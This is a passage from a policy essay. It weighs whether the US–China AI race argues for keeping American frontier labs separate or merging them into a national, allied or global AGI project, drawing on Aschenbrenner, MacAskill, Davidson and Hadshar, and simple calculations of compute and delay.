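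China's chip industry is the best evidence that American policy can produce this kind of reaction. Chan says that two rounds of American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a national priority. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas before 2023 Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more.

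But Beijing was reacting to what Washington did, and an embargo is a stronger provocation than talk. It is much less clear that speeches about AGI have changed what Chinese leaders want. Alibaba announced its AGI goal a month after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention, so competition at home explains the announcement at least as well as American officials' statements do. The claim that race talk causes racing is plausible, and would be more so if the US government set up the kind of crash programme that the congressional commission recommended in 2024.

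Those who fear China can reply that its present intentions are a poor guide, because a government can change its aims in weeks, while a country may need years to regain a lost lead. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that the contest could look very different "if and when the CCP mobilizes". Beijing has already shown that it can direct a whole industry towards a national goal, and it would have strong reason to hide the early stages of an effort to reach AGI.

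This reply supports watching China, guarding American laboratories and thinking carefully before selling China the best chips, because failures in these areas would be hard to make up for later. But it gives little reason to reject a testing rule, because American policy can change quickly too. If China began a crash programme, Congress could suspend the rule, or a president could withdraw an executive order the same day. Even a determined Chinese government would need time. Chan thinks China is probably years away from commercially producing the most advanced chipmaking machines.

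A halt is different because developers could start training again soon after the government lifted it, but they would not get back the lost months. If China had changed its mind during a year-long halt, the United States might not find out until it had lost its lead.

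## Whether competition with China favours separate firms or a single project

AI companies usually cite China to argue that the government should leave them alone. Merging them into a single project would constrain them much more than any safety law, because each company would lose control of its main product. But competition with China is an argument against a merger only if separate companies would advance faster than the merged project. If the merged project would be faster, keeping the companies apart would help China, which is a reason to merge them.

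### Proposals for a government-led effort

In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to argue for public funding of OpenAI rather than of an American state project. Intelligence agencies found no evidence that the Chinese programme existed, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. If it had existed, it would have been at least as good a reason to fund a government laboratory as to subsidise a private one.

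In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the best-known official proposal. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and noted that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The government could therefore carry out the recommendation by paying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to compete with each other, without merging them.

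Kuiken had urged the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, with no warning from the intelligence agencies. DeepSeek's R1 did surprise many Americans two months after the recommendation. But no evidence can reassure people who always assume that China is further ahead than it looks, so this reasoning would justify a crash programme whatever China was doing. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That is a reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one if both would obey their owners, but not if neither would.

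Leopold Aschenbrenner had gone further that June in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, predicting that some form of government AGI project would be under way by about 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the military probably wouldn't employ them directly. Instead, the laboratories, cloud companies and government would form a joint venture, which might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. It would still be a national project, because a single effort directed by the government would replace the competing ones.

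Aschenbrenner argued that Chinese spies would steal the models unless the intelligence agencies helped to protect them. He wanted Western countries to bring their best scientists together and use every chip they could find. He also thought a merged project could spend some of its lead on safety, whereas competing companies would each worry about being overtaken if they slowed down. His remaining reason has little to do with China. He thought it reckless to let a chief executive command what might be the most powerful weapon ever built.

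Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast and called the project inevitable. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who research how society should prepare for very capable AI, disagree in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect rising training costs to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could also get much of what it wants through defence contracts. So far, events fit their view better. In early December 2026, the American frontier developers were still separate companies, and the government was gaining influence over them through soft nationalization. But the period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has up to two years left.

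The Genesis Mission is the closest existing programme to a single national project, but it falls well short of one. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which starts from the premise that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The order required the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, along with other resources, into one platform for scientific research. According to Tech Policy Press, the platform is for six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

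*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who runs the mission, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But the mission is about using AI in science, and it doesn't absorb OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which continue to train competing models.

A real national project would be much harder to set up. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of research into how the government could run one and how it might fail, and on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals. It gives the security of frontier research as a main reason for the government to get more involved, but still warns that setting up and securing such a project "wouldn't be easy".

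### Allied versions

Transformer notes that Dario Amodei credited his 2024 plan for an "entente" of democracies to a draft from the think tank RAND. Under the plan, authoritarian countries could either become democracies and share in AI's economic benefits or face an alliance with a superior, AI-equipped military.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) described such a coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend each other with AI, and agree on compatible safety rules. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The American lead is currently only about seven months, so the comparison better describes a gap he hopes for or fears than the present one.

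Like the entente, this coalition would not be an allied project, because Amodei wants "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". Anthropic would not have to share its models with OpenAI, Britain or Japan. This arrangement suits Anthropic, but Amodei also has a more principled reason for it. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both, some of which a merger would remove.

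In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest an institution, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, that could run a true allied project. They take Intelsat as proof that the United States can share a strategic technology with its allies and still keep control. They think a small founding group matters for speed, since Intelsat's original members signed their first agreements two years after Congress committed the United States to a global satellite system.

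MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI would be a harder case. It would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the United States might refuse to share it. American developers also depend on allies in a way that the satellite builders did not. TSMC in Taiwan makes their chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories can't currently replace. This gives allies more bargaining power, which could make them more willing to join but could also slow the negotiations.

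MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a detailed plan. The founders would be the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. All countries in good standing would share 10 percent, and further members and investors could buy the remaining 23 percent.

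Ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority of votes, which Washington would hold alone. Major decisions, such as which laboratory gets the contract or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four of the eight other founders could therefore block a major decision. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but every founder would have a switch that could shut them all down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that no country could take the whole model for itself.

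Members would promise not to train models with more than a set amount of computing, 10²⁷ operations in the draft treaty, without the project's permission. The project itself would do training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants it to get far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and would gladly accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for that control. He thinks the plan is the best feasible option, but he isn't confident of this and expects many of the details to be wrong.

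### What a merger would gain and lose

The clearest gain from a merger is pooled computing power. Three companies that each train a similar model use about three times as much computing power as one would need. A merged project could use the difference to train a larger model or run more experiments. But companies also use their chips to serve customers, and if the government moved all of those chips to research, it would have to replace the lost revenue.

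Davidson and Hadshar expect pooled computing to speed up American development, but they list several things that could cancel the gain, including bureaucracy, less innovation and Chinese retaliation. They don't estimate the size of any of these effects, and they conclude that the net effect on the race is unclear.

Less competition among US companies could mean fewer good ideas. If a research director at one company rejects a promising method, another company can still try it, and if it works, the first company has to catch up. In a merged project, one person could reject it for the whole country. But companies keep their best methods secret from each other, and a merger would let researchers combine them.

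A merger could also drive away staff. Aschenbrenner's security plan includes "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, which researchers who could get well-paid jobs elsewhere may not accept. MacAskill worries that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project, and thinks an international one would attract more of them. Strict vetting could also exclude people with ties to China, where many of the top AI researchers earned their first degree. Some of those excluded would probably go to companies in other countries or return to China.

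Setting up the project would take time, as it did with the atomic bomb in Aschenbrenner's own history. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about a bomb in 1939, but the government first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and it did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941. Leo Szilard, another physicist who had pressed for the bomb project, believed that slow officials had delayed it by at least a year. If AI work stopped for a year while officials organised the merger, the US would lose more than its whole current lead. It would lose much less if the companies kept training models in the meantime.

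A merger would probably make models harder to steal, because spies would have fewer organisations to attack. Suppose three companies each have a 20 percent chance of losing their best model to Chinese spies in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). A single project would then be safer unless extra attention from Chinese intelligence raised its risk above 49 percent.

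But as Davidson and Hadshar point out, the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. If that reduced each company's risk to 5 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 14 percent. A merged project could also be harder to protect than the separate companies if it had more staff and buildings than all of them combined. Much of the security argument for a merger therefore supports government help with security, which companies could receive without merging.

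### An illustrative calculation

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If each American developer's computing power grows at that rate, and three companies with equal computing power merge, the joint project starts with three times as much as any of them had alone. A single company would need about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) to reach that level, so merging gains about 14 months of growth in computing power.

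If the project can use only half of the pool, because the rest is still serving customers or is in data centres that engineers can't link, it has 1.5 times as much computing power as one company, and the gain is only about five months.

More generally, if n equal companies merge, the project can use a share s of their computing, and the merger stops work for d months, the gain in months is:

9 × log₂(n × s) − d

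| Share of the pool the project can use | Gain with no delay | Result after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 14 months | 8 months gained |
| Half | 5 months | About 1 month lost |
| One third | None | 6 months lost |

To do better than a separate company, the project has to use at least 53 percent of the pool with a six-month delay and at least 84 percent with a year's delay. On these assumptions, merging the companies would lengthen the American lead if the government did it quickly and put nearly all of their chips to work, but would shorten it if the government did it slowly or clumsily.

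The calculation overstates the benefit of merging in some ways. It assumes that the companies are equal, but the American lead over China depends on the best American company. If that company already has half of the computing power to be pooled, merging only doubles its share, and the gain is nine months instead of 14. A six-month delay would reduce that gain to three months.

It also equates growth in computing with progress in AI. If half of progress comes from computing and half from better methods, a jump worth 14 months of computing growth is worth only about seven months of progress. After a six-month delay, the project would be about one month ahead of where the separate companies would have been, even if it could use every chip.

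Pooling produces a one-time gain, whereas the harm from losing competition would continue. Suppose the project gains eight months after accounting for the delay, but without competition it advances 20 percent more slowly than the companies would have. It would then lose about 2.4 months a year relative to them, which would erase the gain in a little over three years. On these numbers, someone could reasonably favour the merger if they think AGI is two years away, or oppose it if they expect the race to last for decades.

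A merged project might also do better than these examples suggest. The government could supply it with more electricity or buy chips on a scale no company could afford, and the project's researchers might make faster progress by sharing their methods. But the government could also provide power and chips to separate companies, so only gains that require a merger should count in its favour.

### Sabotage and a Chinese response

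These calculations leave out how China would respond. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would not wait quietly while a Manhattan Project for AI gave the United States a permanent advantage. They expect a threatened rival to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. A project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would be hard to hide.

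Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. They say that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looked harmless. But they note that states have started wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think the danger would be greatest if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Davidson and Hadshar mention a blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips, as another way China might respond.

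Chinese leaders could feel just as threatened by three private companies close to superintelligence. A merger would make the threat look worse, because it would show that the American government intended to build it first. It would also leave the United States without a backup. An attack that disabled one of three similar companies for a year would barely reduce the American lead, but the same attack on a single project would set the country back a full year.

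China could also respond by merging its own developers. If four equal Chinese companies pooled all their computing, and that computing was growing at the US rate, they would gain 18 months, compared with 14 for the American merger. The American lead would therefore shrink by about four months. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that China might be faster and more efficient at centralising.

So far Beijing has left its companies to compete. Transformer reports that China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A merger of American companies might lead Beijing to merge its own, although a shortage of chips would still limit the combined project. An American official who cites China in favour of a merger has to assume either that China would respond weakly or that the United States would merge its companies much better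 than China would.

### National, allied and global projects compared

| | National project | Allied project | Global project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States | United States and partner countries | Includes China |
| How it could help the United States stay ahead | Pooled American computing; strong security | Allied money, researchers and control of chip supplies | It could not, because China would share the results |
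| What could slow it down | Merger delay, bureaucracy, lost competition | The same, plus negotiations among governments | The same, plus distrust between the United States and China |
| Direction of the race argument | In favour, if the project beats separate companies | In favour, if allies add more speed than they cost or slow China down | Against |

For someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China, the choice between a national and an allied project depends on what the allies contribute. They may add relatively little computing power to what American companies already have, but they control parts of the chip supply that China needs. MacAskill proposes that they promise not to supply countries that break the project's rules. If the project delayed the United States by three months and China by nine, the American lead would grow by six months. MacAskill also suggests that if Washington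 excluded its allies, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States or sell it to China.

Allies would slow some decisions down, and more governments would have secrets to protect. MacAskill limits the delay by giving allies a say over only a few major questions, but one of these is when to deploy a model. Anyone who cares only about speed would remove the founders' veto over deployment, because four founders could stop the project from using an important model it had completed just ahead of China.

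MacAskill includes the veto because he is concerned about concentrated power as well as speed. He thinks a coalition is less likely than a single country to use superintelligence to establish a dictatorship, since each member would fear the others and demand safeguards. Concentrated power is also the main reason Davidson and Hadshar think, very tentatively, that merging Western developers would do more harm than good. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its abuses, and the people running it would work closely with the most powerful government in the world.

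Aschenbrenner sees the same danger in leaving the companies alone, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts the courts, Congress and military officers who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts any company's board. But his model is the nuclear chain of command, and Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. The race argument can't settle this disagreement, because it implies that any American lead is good, whoever controls it.

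A project founded to beat China might also be unable to slow down for safety. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a bigger lead would give the United States more time to pause, but that pausing could be politically harder after a merger justified by the race. This seriously weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that a merged project would spend some of its lead on safety. The project could slow down without an American competitor overtaking it, but its directors would have to explain the pause to politicians who had funded it to beat China.

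The race with China is an argument against a global project. If American and Chinese researchers built the same models together, neither country would have a lead, and China would get the technology that supporters of the race argument want the US to get first. The case for including China is based on other fears, chiefly that competition will lead to war or to an AI that nobody controls. MacAskill thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than the one he proposes and more likely to include China. But he thinks it would be less feasible, because it would need more concessions to authoritarian countries and could get stuck in the Security Council.

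In his own plan, he proposes that the founders invite China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make Chinese membership easier. China could then buy votes and frontier chips in return for keeping its own training below the limit. Supporters of export controls would call this surrendering America's main advantage, though the United States would have much less need for a lead if inspectors could reliably confirm that China was keeping to the limit. People who fear China could accept that bargain only if they trusted the inspections.

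Talk of a race could make such a bargain harder to reach. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### Companies inside and outside a project

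A merger would help some companies more than others. Suppose the largest of three developers has half of their combined computing, the next has a third and the smallest has a sixth. If the project can use the whole pool, joining it gives the largest company's researchers the equivalent of nine months of growth in computing, the middle company's 14 months, and the smallest company's 23. The smallest company gains the most, so it has the strongest reason to argue that America can beat China only by pooling its resources. The largest can argue that the country already has a winner and should avoid disrupting it.

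The terms of the contract could easily matter more than computing power. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would hire one or more companies to do the work, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A contractor would get a larger training budget than it could raise alone. The project would own the resulting models, although its members could vote to let a private company sell them. Developers without a contract would need permission to train above the limit, which would probably stop them from developing frontier models. They could still buy non-voting shares in the project.

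A company that expects such a contract therefore has a reason to say that only a unified effort can beat China, while one that expects to be left out has a reason to say that a government monopoly would lose the American lead. Both would be using the race argument as leverage, but either could still be right. They might also change sides if the terms changed, as Westinghouse did when RCA gave it shares.

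There is a little evidence of how AI companies think about this. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, suggested building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In 2026, shortly after OpenAI gained a Pentagon deal, Altman said that AGI might be better as a government project. But he thought such a project unlikely, and Hedley's story is one person's recollection of a conversation, so neither is much evidence of what the companies would do if the government proposed a merger.

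A company arguing for a place inside a project would have to show that the project would still be ahead after the months lost to the merger. It would need figures for how much of the pooled computing researchers could use, how many of its competitors' staff would stay, and how long work would stop. It would also have to explain why the government should not pay several companies to compete instead, as Kuiken's version of a Manhattan Project allows. A Chinese breakthrough would not be enough to justify a merger, because it would be a reason to go faster and merging might not speed up the work.

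A company excluded from a single project would have to show that competition is worth more than pooling computing power. The best evidence would be important methods that it had discovered and the project's likely contractor had missed or rejected. A company whose models trailed the leader's by a year would struggle to do this, since the project could take over its chips and hire its best researchers. It would also have to address security, for example by agreeing to let the government guard its data centres and vet its staff. If it refused, officials could fairly say that keeping it independent made it easier for China to steal American models.

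Some designs for a single project would reduce conflict between the two sides. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a project that does only the initial training and safety testing, then gives several private companies access to models close to its best, which they could adapt and sell. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and to encourage useful ones such as forecasting. If developers could separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones, companies outside the project could keep much of their business and would have less reason to oppose it. However, this separation may not be technically possible.
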